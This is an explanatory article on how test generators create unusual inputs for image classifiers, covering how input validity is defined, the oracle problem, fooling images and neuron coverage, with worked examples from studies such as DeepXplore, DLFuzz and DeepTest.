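# Corner-Case Test Inputs for Image Classifiers: Where They Come From, When They Are Valid, and When a Failure Is a Genuine Error

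## Why a classifier's failure on an unusual image needs checking

An image classifier is a program that takes a digital image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "dog" or "ship". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn to label images from a large collection of labelled examples. Classifiers are used in medicine and automated driving, where a wrong label can do harm, so researchers look for a classifier's mistakes before it goes into service.

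One way to find a classifier's failures is to write a test generator, a program that produces images meant to cause them. The generator records every image that receives an unexpected label. Whether that label is wrong depends on what the image shows, which the generator usually cannot determine.

### From pixels to a label

A computer stores an image as an array of numbers. A greyscale image 28 pixels wide and 28 high is 784 numbers, each from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and a colour image has three numbers for every pixel. The classifier uses these numbers to compute one score for each label on its list and returns the label with the highest score.

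Stanford CS231n (2025), a university course on computer vision, works through the simplest case, using a four-pixel image and three possible labels. The pixel values are 56, 231, 24 and 2. For each label, the classifier stores four weights and a constant. It multiplies each pixel value by its weight, then adds the products and the constant. The weights for "cat" are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0 and the constant is 1.1, so the cat score is 11.2 − 115.5 + 2.4 + 4 + 1.1 = −96.8. The same steps give 437.9 for "dog" and 60.75 for "ship" (the slide prints 61.95, which leaves out the constant of −1.2). The classifier returns "dog", the label with the highest score. A neural network runs the pixels through many layers of such sums, with simple non-linear steps in between, but it also ends with one raw score per label.

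Most networks then convert the raw scores into numbers that look like probabilities, using a function called softmax. If o_j is the raw score for label j, the softmax score of that label for an image x, as *Radial Prediction Layer* (2019) sets it out, is

p(j | x) = exp(o_j) / Σ_i exp(o_i)

where the sum runs over all the labels. Every result lies between 0 and 1, and together they add up to 1. Raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Raw scores of −8, −9 and −10 also become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, because the formula keeps the differences between the scores and throws away their overall level. Softmax therefore ranks the labels against one another. It has no way to express that none of them fits.

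### An answer for every array

Softmax assumes that every image belongs to one of the listed classes, which *Radial Prediction Layer* calls the closed-world assumption. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) gives the example of a network whose only classes are cat and dog. If the network is given a photograph of a cactus, it has to return "cat" or "dog". If a photograph contains both a cat and a dog, the network may detect strong evidence of both but still return 0.5 for each, as if it were uncertain, because the scores must add up to 1. Without that constraint, it might have given each 0.9.

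Ordinary software often rejects invalid inputs. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, give the example of a function that computes the square root of a positive number. If it receives a negative number, it should raise an error, because the input breaks a precondition, a requirement that the programmer wrote into the code. A neural network checks only the shape of the input array, so an animal classifier given a picture of a car returns the name of an animal, with no error message. Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026) point out in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* that because a network processes any input in the right format, a failure may reflect a change in what the image means rather than a weakness in the model.

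There are 256^784 possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, a number with 1,889 digits, and nearly all of these images look like static. A digit classifier assigns a digit to every one of them.

Developers can try to make a classifier detect foreign images, most obviously by rejecting any image whose highest softmax score falls below a threshold. In the experiments of *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), the scores for foreign images differed enough from those for ordinary test images to make detection possible, though the paper warns against reading a softmax score directly as confidence. The method fails when a foreign image gets a high score, and *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) still treats that overconfidence as a problem to be fixed. *Handling Out-of-Distribution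 Data* (2025) describes another approach, OpenMax, which adds a layer to the network to estimate how likely it is that an image belongs to an unknown class. Without an added method of this kind, the classifier returns a label from its list for any input.

### Corner cases and the ordinary test set

Engineers call a rare situation at the margin of a system's expected operation a "corner case", and it may reveal faults that normal use never exposes. For example, a loudspeaker might distort only when the volume and bass are both at maximum and the air is humid. The term extends "edge case", which refers to a problem at one extreme setting, to problems that occur where several extremes meet. A machine with ten settings, each with a minimum and a maximum, has 2^10 = 1,024 corners, so a tester could check them all.

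Images have no such list of settings, so the term "corner case" is looser for them. A corner case for an image classifier is an unusual input that it may fail on, at the edge of what its developers intend it to handle. An example is a handwritten 9 whose loop barely closes.

Researchers in automated driving have tried hardest to define corner cases precisely. In *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving*, Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues (2021) describe them as unexpected and unknown situations, which vision systems often miss because nothing like them occurred in training. In *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) object that most definitions rely on examples that people happen to find difficult. They point out that one earlier scheme lists a traffic jam as an anomaly, although the automated systems that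 BMW and Daimler sell operate only in traffic jams. They instead define a corner case as an image-label pair whose probability under the collected data is close to zero. The cause may be a strange object in a familiar scene, or a change to the whole image, such as fog, when the contents are familiar. Under this definition, a corner case can stop being one, as fog does once developers add enough foggy images to the collection.

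The definition also explains why an ordinary test set contains so few corner cases. Developers normally gather one collection of labelled images and split it into a training set, a validation set for tuning, and a test set for measuring the finished classifier. Kinds of images that are nearly absent from the collection are therefore nearly absent from all three sets. *A-Eye* (2022) states that training data contains few, if any, rare or unusual scenes.

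A classifier's test score is a poor measure of how it handles rare conditions. Suppose one image in 10,000 shows a certain rare condition. A random test set of 10,000 images then contains one such image on average and has about a 37% chance of containing none. A classifier that always fails on the condition loses only about 0.01 percentage points of accuracy, which nobody would notice. Test generators are meant to supply the rare images that random test sets lack.

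Rarity alone is a poor guide to whether an image is a fair test of a classifier. In a collection of animal pictures, a photograph of a car and a photograph of an animal in a very odd pose both have a probability close to zero, but only the animal photograph is a fair test of an animal classifier. A tester therefore also needs to know whether an image is valid, meaning that it belongs to the task. Riccio and Tonella count an image as valid if a person can confidently give it a label from the task's own list. Other definitions rely instead on statistical resemblance to the training data.

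Much of the research on test generators uses the same four public datasets:

- MNIST consists of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels each, with the digit centred on a black background.
- SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains 600,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, cropped from photographs of house numbers, in which neighbouring digits sometimes intrude.
- CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images, also 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes of animals and vehicles.
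- ImageNet-1K is far larger and more varied, with 1,431,167 real-world images in 1,000 classes such as "pizza".

### The oracle problem

Testing a program means running it on an input and comparing the output with the correct one. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define a test oracle as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour, and they call the difficulty of obtaining one the oracle problem. The oracle is trivial for a program that squares numbers, because the output must equal the input times itself, but it is harder to obtain for most programs. They note that researchers had by then worked for nearly four decades on generating test inputs automatically, and that none of those advances settled what the correct output for a generated input should be.

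The survey sorts the available oracles into kinds, and they suit image classifiers poorly. A formal specification could serve as an oracle, but nobody can define a 9 in terms of pixel values, which is why developers train networks on examples. An obvious breakdown such as a crash can serve as an oracle with no extra work, but a classifier does not crash on an image of the right size. Barr and colleagues write that when everything else is inadequate, the final source is a human being. People labeled the images in the four datasets, but a generator can produce new images far faster than people can look at them.

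Testers derive the remaining kind of oracle from a known relation between inputs. Test generators for images mostly rely on this kind. They start with a seed image that has a known label and that the classifier gets right, change it slightly, and assume that the new image keeps the same label. If the classifier's output changes, they record a failure. Riccio and Tonella found that the existing generators took for granted both that the label stayed the same and that the new images were valid.

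LATTE, a generator built by Duan and colleagues, records an image when the classifier's prediction for it differs from the prediction for the seed. They say explicitly that such a difference is not a definite error, and interpret it as a sign that the classifier's decisions are unstable around the seed. They also run a version that needs no label, which uses two classifiers and records an image when they disagree. If the image has exactly one correct label, a disagreement proves that at least one of the classifiers is wrong, but not which. If the image shows nothing on the list of labels, a disagreement proves nothing about either classifier's ability to recognise what is on the list.

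The assumption about seed labels is that the output should stay the same if the correct answer has. *VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) states this condition explicitly and checks it for models that take an image together with a text, where a small edit to the image can make a true statement false. It first filters out altered inputs that are likely to have a new answer. For each remaining input that produces a wrong-looking output, a separate model judges whether the expected answer survived the alteration, and only then whether the output is wrong. Even after the filtering, the judge confirmed only 81.7% of these suspected failures. The judge also makes mistakes. Measured against human labels, between 88.8% and 94.6% of the failures it confirmed were real. These figures should not be applied to plain image classifiers, which are a different kind of model, but the same condition holds for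 both. In its comparison with earlier work, *VLTest* lists two generators for image classifiers, SINVAD and CIT4DNN, as not checking the expected answer at all.

### A handwritten 9 that comes out as 4

Take a seed image from MNIST that everyone reads as a 9. The classifier gives the label 9 a softmax score of 0.97 and the label 4 a score of 0.02. (The scores here are invented for illustration.) A test generator now changes the image step by step and needs some signal to tell it whether it is getting closer to a failure. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, use the gap between the score of the expected label and the highest score of any other label:

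gap = score of expected label − highest score among the other labels

The gap between the score for 9 and the score for 4 starts at 0.97 − 0.02 = 0.95. The generator keeps the changes that shrink it. After some rounds, the score for 9 has dropped to 0.41 and the score for 4 has risen to 0.52, so the gap is −0.11. A negative gap means the classifier now returns 4, so the search stops and saves the image as a failure.

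The formula doesn't take into account what the image shows. The gap turns negative if the classifier misclassifies a 9, but also if the changes have opened the top of the loop and made a good 4. Maryam and colleagues illustrate the possibilities with three images that all had the expected label 9.

In one of them, the digit is still a 9. The image is valid and the alteration preserved the label, so the output 4 is the classifier's error. If someone chose the changes to cause the mistake, security researchers also call the image an adversarial example.

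Another image now shows a different digit instead of a 9. If that digit is a 4, the classifier has read it correctly, and the error is in the label that the generator carried over from the seed. If developers then add the saved images to the training data, the 4 labeled as a 9 can teach the classifier to confuse the two digits.

The remaining image shows no digit. The output 4 is wrong, but any other output would also have been wrong, because the only labels are 0 to 9. Whether this counts against the system depends on what it is used for. A machine that reads postcodes may well encounter smudges and should reject them, so its developers would want to know that it reads a smudge as a 4. But the system lacks a safeguard for rejecting such images, and making it better at telling nines from fours would not add one.

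The generator's log records all three cases the same way, as an expected 9 and a received 4. Researchers also use these logged failures to compare generators. A standard measure, as Maryam and colleagues describe it, is the number of failures a generator triggers within a given budget. A generator that often turns nines into fours scores well on that measure, even if the classifier reads all of those fours correctly.

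## What makes an input valid

To remove the smudges from a generator's log, a tester needs a rule that separates them from the digits. Researchers use four main rules. An image either passes or fails each one, and many images pass some rules but fail others.

### People can confidently label it

*An image passes if a person who knows the task can confidently give it a label from the task's list.*

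Riccio and Tonella adopt this definition. To apply it, they showed each generated digit to two people, who could choose one of the ten digits or "not a handwritten digit". If the two disagreed about whether the image was valid, the researchers excluded it. For ImageNet-1K, which has too many labels to list, people chose among the expected label, the label the classifier had returned, "another real-world object" and "no real-world objects". The third answer covers both other ImageNet-1K classes and objects outside those classes, so this question is looser than the definition.

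The main argument for the human test is that nobody can call an output wrong without a right answer to compare it with, and an image that people can label has one. People also define the task, since a 9 is whatever readers accept as a 9. The drawbacks are that asking people costs money and the result depends on who is asked. A radiologist can confidently label a scan that means nothing to a layperson, which is why the definition refers to experts in the task.

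### It is in-distribution

*An image passes if a statistical measure rates it as similar enough to the training data.*

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, base this definition on what training can achieve. If S(i) is the correct output for an input i and N(i) is the network's output, developers aim for accuracy only on the set of valid inputs, V:

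Pr( N(i) = S(i) | i ∈ V ) ≥ 1 − ε

The formula means that if an input i comes from V, the network's output is correct with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is the error rate the developers accept. Dola and colleagues take V to be the distribution the training images came from. The formula applies only to inputs from V, so a wrong label on any other image doesn't contradict it.

Berend, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Cats are not fish*, apply the same reasoning to failures, distinguishing errors that reveal a fault in the model from outliers that it cannot handle because the training data contained nothing like them. In their study of 42 networks and 1.2 million test images, retraining a network on failures chosen with the training distribution in mind worked up to 21.5% better than retraining that ignored the distribution.

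*Distribution Awareness for AI System Testing* (Berend, 2021) sets an exact threshold for validity. A scoring method rates how unlike the training data each image is, and the rule rejects any image that scores above the 99th percentile of the training data's own scores. It therefore rejects about 1% of the training images as well. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, the rule cut the number of reported failures from 24,646 to 10,983. It also removed many new images that the classifier labelled correctly, cutting their number from 1,113 to 425.

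Berend then retrained the network on failures that had passed the test. The retrained network was 10.05% more accurate than one retrained on randomly chosen failures. Retraining only on failures that the test had rejected lowered accuracy by 54.62% on average. He measured accuracy on 2,000 other generated failures, so the experiment doesn't show how much the retraining would help with photographs the network encounters in use.

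The in-distribution test is poorly suited to finding corner cases. If a corner case is an image with near-zero probability under the collected data, as Schmidt and colleagues propose, a strict test throws out the images the tester wanted. A looser threshold keeps more of them but also lets in more foreign images. A failure caused by missing training data is still a failure to the user, and the developers may be able to fix it by collecting more images.

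Researchers also disagree about what "outside the distribution" should mean. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, describe two kinds of departure from the training data. In a covariate shift, the image looks different but the label stays the same, as when a model trained on photographs is shown a cartoon. In a semantic shift, the image shows a class the model never learned. Ahmed and Courville, in *Detecting Semantic Anomalies*, argue that the departures that matter in practice are semantic ones, judged for a stated context. By that standard, a cartoon dog would pass and a car would fail, which brings the test much closer to the human one.

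Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, propose instead to detect any input that the model cannot predict correctly. That is a sensible goal for a safeguard that runs alongside a deployed classifier. It would be circular as a definition of validity, because every image the classifier got wrong would count as invalid and testing could never find an error.

### It differs from a valid image only by a permitted change

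*An image passes if someone can make it from a valid image using only changes on an agreed list, within agreed limits.*

This definition determines both whether an image is valid and what its label is. If everyone agrees that slightly darkening a 9 leaves it a 9, then the darkened image is valid and its label is 9, without anyone having to look at it or model the training data. Security researchers often set the limit as a maximum distance between the pixel values of the original and altered images. Another option is a measure of visual similarity. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) describes work by Hu and colleagues that separates valid from invalid images with a metric based on visual information fidelity, which estimates how much of the original's visible information survives in the altered image.

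The limit has to apply to the total change. Riccio and Tonella found that the pixel-altering generators they studied either had no limit or limited only each single step. One of them, DeepXplore, can brighten or darken a whole image, and it turned some seed images almost completely white or black. Suppose each step can add 20 to every pixel value. One step leaves a 9 readable, but after 13 steps every pixel has reached the maximum of 255, and the image is a white square still labeled 9.

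The definition also requires a valid starting image. An unaltered photograph must therefore meet one of the other definitions before this one can apply to altered versions of it.

### It falls within the stated operating conditions

*An image passes if it meets every condition that the developers have stated for the system's use.*

The developers of an image classifier can state which inputs it is meant to handle. For an animal classifier, they could specify photographs of animals taken by a fixed outdoor camera in any weather. Such a statement is the closest equivalent to a precondition in ordinary software, since a failure outside the stated conditions is not a bug. Engineers of automated vehicles call it an operational design domain.

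*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) defines an error as a departure from the expected output "under specific task specifications and operational conditions". With this definition, developers and customers can agree before testing on which failures count.

Most research on test generators cannot use this definition, because datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10 come with a list of labels but don't specify the conditions in which a classifier will operate. Developers can also abuse the definition by excluding conditions their system handles badly. If a classifier fails in fog, they can write "clear weather only", but this is honest only if the operator then switches the system off in fog.

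### Five images under the four definitions

The table below applies the definitions to two systems. One reads house numbers. Its developers trained it on colour photographs and state that it takes photographs from a colour camera. Its testers permit small changes to a digit's outline and the removal of colour. The other system labels animals. Its developers trained it on photographs taken in clear weather and state that it takes outdoor photographs of animals in any weather. Its testers permit added fog. (These settings are invented for illustration.)

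| Image | People can label it | In-distribution | Permitted change | Stated conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-and-white house number, unlike any training photograph | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail: the camera takes colour photographs |
| Incoherent patchwork of familiar textures | Fail | Pass | Fail: no valid original | Fail: shows no animal |
| Cartoon dog | Pass | Fail | Fail: redrawing is not on the list | Fail: not a photograph |
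| Photograph so heavily fogged that nobody can make out the animal | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Car given to the animal classifier | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The house number and the patchwork come from Riccio and Tonella's experiments. The generator DeepJanus produced the house numbers in black and white by turning each digit into an adjustable outline and redrawing it. Two programs that test whether an image resembles the training data accepted at most 1% of them as valid. People accepted 61% of the ones on which they agreed with one another.

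SINVAD produced the patchworks while generating images for an ImageNet classifier. Both programs accepted all of its images, although people saw some of them as meaningless assemblies of unrelated parts. The small-scale textures were all familiar from the training data, and the programs could reproduce them well. A better statistical measure might reject such images, so a "pass" depends partly on the software available.

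The fogged photograph meets both the permitted-change and stated-conditions criteria, even though its label can't be recovered from the image. Outdoor cameras do produce such pictures, so developers have good reason to include them in the operating conditions. But a tester who marks the classifier wrong for returning "fox" instead of "dog" is expecting it to identify an animal that no person could identify either.

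Several of the results depend on the developers' or testers' choices. With enough foggy photographs in the training data, the fogged image would pass as in-distribution. If the testers allowed redrawing, the cartoon dog could pass as a permitted change. The human test depends only on the list of labels and the people who answer, so it is the best basis for deciding whether a classifier has mislabelled something, even though it takes the most work to apply. The in-distribution test is better suited to the narrower question of whether the network has learned what it could from its training data.

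### Why a valid image need not be realistic

Realism is the degree to which an image resembles, or could be, one the classifier would receive in use. Riccio and Tonella distinguish it from validity with the example of a digitally altered dog that looks extremely unrealistic but that people may still recognise as an animal. A cartoon dog is another such case. A photograph of a car is completely realistic but invalid for an animal classifier.

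An image's validity depends on the classifier's labels, while its realism depends on where the classifier is used. If the developers add "car" to the list of labels, the photograph of the car becomes valid but no more realistic. Moving the classifier from a photo library to a website for comics would make the cartoon dog a realistic input without affecting its validity. Realism is also a matter of degree, whereas a tester has to make a yes-or-no decision about an image's validity before counting a failure on it.

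A failure on a valid but unrealistic image is a real mistake, since people can see the right answer and the classifier missed it, but it gives little information about how often users will meet the problem. Riccio and Tonella consider generators that alter individual pixels more relevant to security testing than to testing ordinary function, because such corruptions seldom occur outside an attack or a camera fault. A team with time to fix one problem would usually do better to start with a failure that its users are likely to see.

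### The case for testing with invalid inputs

A deployed classifier will receive invalid images, as a postcode reader receives smudges, and may label them with high confidence. A tester who discards all invalid images, as described above, will miss these confident labels.

The classic demonstration is *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014), which used an evolutionary algorithm. For every class, the algorithm stored the image that the network had scored highest so far. At each step, it picked a stored image, altered it at random and had the network score the result. If the new image scored higher than the stored image for any class, it replaced that image.

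They represented the images in two ways. In one, every pixel was a separate number that started at a random value, which produced images like television static. In the other, a formula computed each pixel's value from its position, which produced regular patterns of stripes and repeated shapes. The researchers had hoped the formulas would produce recognisable pictures, because people had already used the same method to breed such pictures.

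For a digit classifier trained on MNIST, both methods soon produced images that looked nothing like digits but that the network labelled with 99.99% confidence. The static took fewer than 50 rounds of evolution. AlexNet, a network trained on ImageNet, was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 rounds, the median confidence across the 1,000 classes was only 21.59%, although 45 classes had an image that scored at least 99%. The patterns produced much higher confidence, with a median of 88.11% after 5,000 rounds. Nguyen and colleagues called the results "fooling images".

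Many of the patterns contained some real feature of the class. The one for "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the one for "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water. The researchers' leading explanation is that a classifier learns only what separates its classes from one another. It divides the whole space of possible images, so the region it assigns to "baseball" can be far larger than the part that contains baseballs. An image deep inside that region gets a high score even if it looks nothing like a baseball.

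Li and colleagues argue in 2025 that a classifier trained on cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as a cat or a dog if the aeroplane has features that separate the two animals. They also trained a network on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to use its internal features to detect photographs of dogs as foreign. The detector scored 0.537 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, so it had not learned the features that distinguish them.

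One remedy is to add a class for foreign images and train the network to use it, which Nguyen and colleagues tried with their fooling images. It failed on MNIST, where the evolutionary algorithm still produced new images that scored 99.99% confidence after 15 rounds of retraining. On ImageNet, one round cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures, which people had bred with the same kind of formula, into the new class. It had apparently learned to detect the formula's style rather than whether an image shows any of the listed classes.

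These results make a strong case for testing how classifiers respond to invalid images. They do not make such images a fair test of whether a classifier can label animals or digits. Rejecting what lies outside the task is a separate requirement. Ordinary software usually has separate code for it, as Dola and colleagues point out, and testers have methods designed specifically for that code. A neural network has no such division, but a tester can still keep two scores:

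labelling accuracy = valid images given the right label / valid images tested

rejection rate = invalid images rejected / invalid images tested

A rejection rate is not enough on its own, because a system that rejects every input has a perfect rejection rate and is useless. A single count of failures can depend more on the generator than on the classifier. If a generator produces twice as many smudges, the number of failures from them doubles, even though the classifier hasn't changed. The distortion could be large, since an average of 42% of the images from the three generators that Dola and colleagues studied were invalid by the in-distribution test.

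Invalid images can also make a set of tests look more thorough than it is. Many generators aim for high neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test image activates beyond a set level. In one of Dola and colleagues' examples, DeepXplore's valid images activated 36 of the 52 neurons in a small digit classifier. Adding the invalid images, which the researchers' own measure had rejected as digits, raised the total to 42.

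The stated operating conditions are the best guide to which invalid images belong in the rejection test. The animal classifier's outdoor camera will capture dense fog and passing cars, so its testers should include both and expect the system to reject them. Evolved static matters less there because a camera is unlikely to produce it by accident, but it matters more where someone has a reason to cheat. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition security system, where an intruder might present a noise pattern instead of a face and bystanders might not realise that anything was wrong.

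## Altering existing images

Most test generators for images alter a seed image and keep its label. Some change the pixels directly, some apply a familiar effect such as blur or fog, and others convert the image into a description of its shapes, edit the description and redraw the image from it. How reliable the label is after the change depends on the rule that limits the change.

### Pixel changes guided by the network

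Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, avoided the need for labels by testing several networks trained for the same task. The networks must all give the seed the same label, c. The generator picks one of them at random, network j, and alters the image so that j stops returning c while the others keep returning it. It also tries to activate a neuron, one of the small computing units that make up a network, that no test image has activated so far. For an image x, it maximises

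Σ_{k≠j} F_k(x)[c] − λ₁ · F_j(x)[c] + λ₂ · f_n(x)

where F_k(x)[c] is network k's softmax score for the label c, f_n(x) is the output of the inactive neuron n, and the tester sets λ₁ and λ₂ to balance the goals. Suppose three networks each give a seed image a score of 0.97 for "9", and λ₁ is 1. The first two terms come to 0.97 + 0.97 − 0.97 = 0.97. If an alteration leaves two networks at 0.90 and pushes network j down to 0.30, they come to 1.50. (The scores are invented.)

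To find such an alteration, the generator computes a gradient, which measures how fast the total would rise if each pixel became brighter. It adjusts the pixel values in the direction of the gradient, step by step, until the networks disagree. Computing the gradient requires access to the networks' internal weights.

The last term in the formula is meant to raise neuron coverage. Pei and colleagues introduced this measure as a counterpart to code coverage, the share of a program's lines that a set of tests runs. Code coverage reveals little about a network, because ten random inputs were enough to run every line of code in all the systems they tested. For a set of test images T and a threshold t,

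neuron coverage = neurons whose output exceeds t for at least one image in T / all neurons

Under the formula printed in the paper, a neuron is covered only if every image activates it, but in the experiments one image is enough. With a threshold of 0.75, ten inputs never covered more than 34% of a network's neurons.

Left alone, the gradient would change pixels in ways no camera could. DeepXplore therefore restricts each step to one of three kinds of change:

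- **Lighting:** every pixel becomes brighter or darker by the same amount.
- **Occlusion:** only the pixels inside one small rectangle change, as if something were blocking part of the lens.
- **Blackout:** pixels inside several tiny squares become darker, like specks of dirt on the lens.

These constraints limit the kind of change but not its total size, so repeated lighting steps can turn an image completely white. Blackout is especially risky for handwritten digits. MNIST digits are white on black, so a dark speck erases part of the stroke, and one speck at the top of the loop can turn a 9 into a good 4.

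DeepXplore changed only the lighting in 2,000 ImageNet seed images and found at least 1,969 disagreements for each of three well-known networks. That count doesn't show how many of the images people could still recognise. Pei and colleagues also used a majority vote among the networks to label new images for retraining. The vote is weak evidence of what an image shows, because the search favours images to which the other networks still give the old label. If a 9 has become a 4 and two of three networks still return 9, the vote gives the image the wrong label.

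Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *DLFuzz*, needed only one network. Their generator compares the network's label for the altered image with its label for the seed, and maximises

Σ c_i − c + λ · Σ n_i

Here c is the score of the seed's label, the c_i are the scores of the labels ranked just below it (four by default), and the n_i are the outputs of ten neurons chosen to raise coverage. The image therefore moves towards the labels that already scored closest to the seed's label.

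DLFuzz relies on small changes to preserve the label. Guo and colleagues set a distance limit of 0.02 between the altered image and the original, but their published algorithm applies it only when deciding which altered images to alter again, so recorded failures can exceed it. For two of the MNIST networks, the average distances were 0.28 and 0.27, well above the limit, though far below DeepXplore's 8.26. The researchers looked through all 366 generated images and found none that had changed class.

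DLFuzz uses the network's own prediction for the seed as the reference, so it records a failure even when the network misclassifies the seed and classifies the altered image correctly. Pixel-altering generators may also stay close to their seeds and leave many other valid images untested, as Riccio and Tonella point out.

### Does higher neuron coverage give better tests?

DeepXplore and DLFuzz are both designed to increase neuron coverage, on the assumption that images that activate more neurons will expose more kinds of error. Pei and colleagues checked this by running DeepXplore on 2,000 MNIST seeds with and without the coverage term, three times each.

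| Run | Neuron coverage, without → with the term | Disagreements found | Average distance from seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.4% → 70.6% | 871 → 776 | 237.9 → 283.3 |
| 2 | 66.7% → 67.8% | 789 → 680 | 194.6 → 253.2 |
| 3 | 68.9% → 70.2% | 734 → 658 | 170.8 → 182.7 |

The coverage term reduced the number of disagreements in every run. Pei and colleagues still count the result as a success because the images moved further from their seeds, which they interpret as greater diversity. They reasonably object to counting failures, since many failures may be only tiny variations on one fault. But they measure distance by summing the pixel differences between an altered image and its seed, and this sum rises just as much when the generator damages the image. The experiment therefore can't show whether the tests became more varied or only more heavily altered.

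Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested the assumption in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They added a term that rewards coverage to existing attack algorithms, then compared the resulting test sets. As coverage rose, the tests tended to find fewer defects, the images tended to be less natural, and the predictions tended to be skewed towards particular classes. Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026), in *TESTIFAI*, likewise write that higher coverage does not necessarily reveal more errors and often leads to less natural inputs.

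Full coverage can also be easy to reach. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports that 25 random inputs can activate nearly all of a network's neurons, and that corner cases still turn up after coverage reaches 100%. Pei and colleagues measured the much lower figure of 34%, but they also found that coverage falls as the threshold for counting a neuron as activated rises. A coverage figure therefore means little without the settings used to measure it.

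In a 2025 survey of 89 studies, Guo and colleagues (not the team behind DLFuzz) still list the link between coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem. On this evidence, higher coverage is not a good reason to prefer one generator over another.

### Named transformations

A tester can also choose changes that have a name and a plausible cause. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, altered road photographs in nine ways, including these:

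- adding between 10 and 100 to every pixel value, which brightens the image
- multiplying every pixel value by 1.2 to 3, which raises the contrast
- rotating the image by 3 to 30 degrees
- blurring it with standard filters
- adding fog or rain with Photoshop effects.

The other transformations shift, enlarge or slant the image.

Each transformation comes with a metamorphic relation, a rule about how the outputs for related inputs should compare. *DeepRoad* (2018) explains the idea with the sine function. Since sin(−x) must equal −sin(x), a tester can catch a faulty sine program without knowing the correct value of either. For an image classifier, the rule is usually that the label should stay the same.

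The networks that Tian and colleagues tested return a steering angle instead of a label. Several slightly different angles can be safe, so the rule includes a tolerance:

(θ_human − θ_altered)² ≤ λ · MSE

θ_human is the recorded angle for the seed image, θ_altered is the network's angle for the altered image, and MSE is the network's mean squared error on unaltered images. A small λ produces false alarms, while a large one hides real failures. The images that broke the rule had a mean squared error of 0.41, against 0.035 for their seeds. Part of that gap is built in, because the rule selects images with large errors.

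The rule fails when the transformation changes the right answer. If DeepTest rotates a road photograph by 30 degrees, the correct steering angle may change too. Similarly, a 6 turned upside down becomes a 9. Tian and colleagues therefore report failures only for transformations and settings where the network's average error stays close to its error on the original images. This removes many false alarms, but it uses the tested network's own errors to determine which transformations are valid. If a network performs badly on nearly every image with heavy rain added, its average error rises and the filter excludes heavy rain, even though the road hasn't changed.

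ImageNet-C is a fixed test set that uses named transformations instead of searching for failures. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* to measure classifiers' robustness to common corruptions, rather than to changes chosen to do the most harm. Every classifier receives the same altered images, so the scores are comparable, unlike failure counts from a generator that adapts its images to each network. They found that relative robustness to corruption had barely changed between AlexNet and the later ResNet networks.

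A fixed list of image corruptions tests only the corruptions it includes. According to *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes ?* (2019), ImageNet-C contains three kinds of noise and four kinds of blur, but no occlusion, shifts or rotations. Listing "fog" as a corruption also doesn't establish how much fog can be added to an image of a dog before the dog is no longer visible.

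### How much change people tolerate

*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) measured how much an image can change before it affects people's decisions, and turned that limit into a requirement. If a change doesn't affect a person's decision, it shouldn't affect the classifier's either. Earlier robustness tests mostly used changes that people could hardly notice, so they missed most of the weather and lighting a camera encounters.

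The settings of a transformation are a poor measure of its effect on people. Brightening a dark photograph makes a car easier to see, while brightening an already bright one by the same amount makes it harder. Hu and colleagues therefore measure the visible result:

visual change = 0, if the change is invisible or improves the image

visual change = 1 − VIF, otherwise

Visual information fidelity (VIF) is 1 when the altered image looks as good as the original and falls towards 0 as its quality declines. A second measure shows whether the change is visible.

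Hu and colleagues began with 50 transformations from existing software and used a checklist of computer-vision hazards to find those that could cause an accident. They also required a continuous range of strengths and kept one transformation per hazard, which left eight: colour shift, contrast, defocus blur, brightness, frost, colour jitter, JPEG compression and noise. About 2,000 people then tried to recognise cars in the altered images, and the researchers used their answers to estimate the largest visual change that left human performance unaffected.

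They use these limits in two kinds of requirement. The first is that a classifier must be at least as accurate on the altered images as on the originals, as long as the visual change stays within the limit, which is 0.84 for frost. That corresponds to a VIF of only 0.16, so people tolerate far more frost than a test limited to invisible changes would include. The second concerns whether the classifier gives the altered image the same label as the original, and its limit for frost is 0.91. Only the first requirement needs correct labels, so a tester can check the second on unlabelled photographs.

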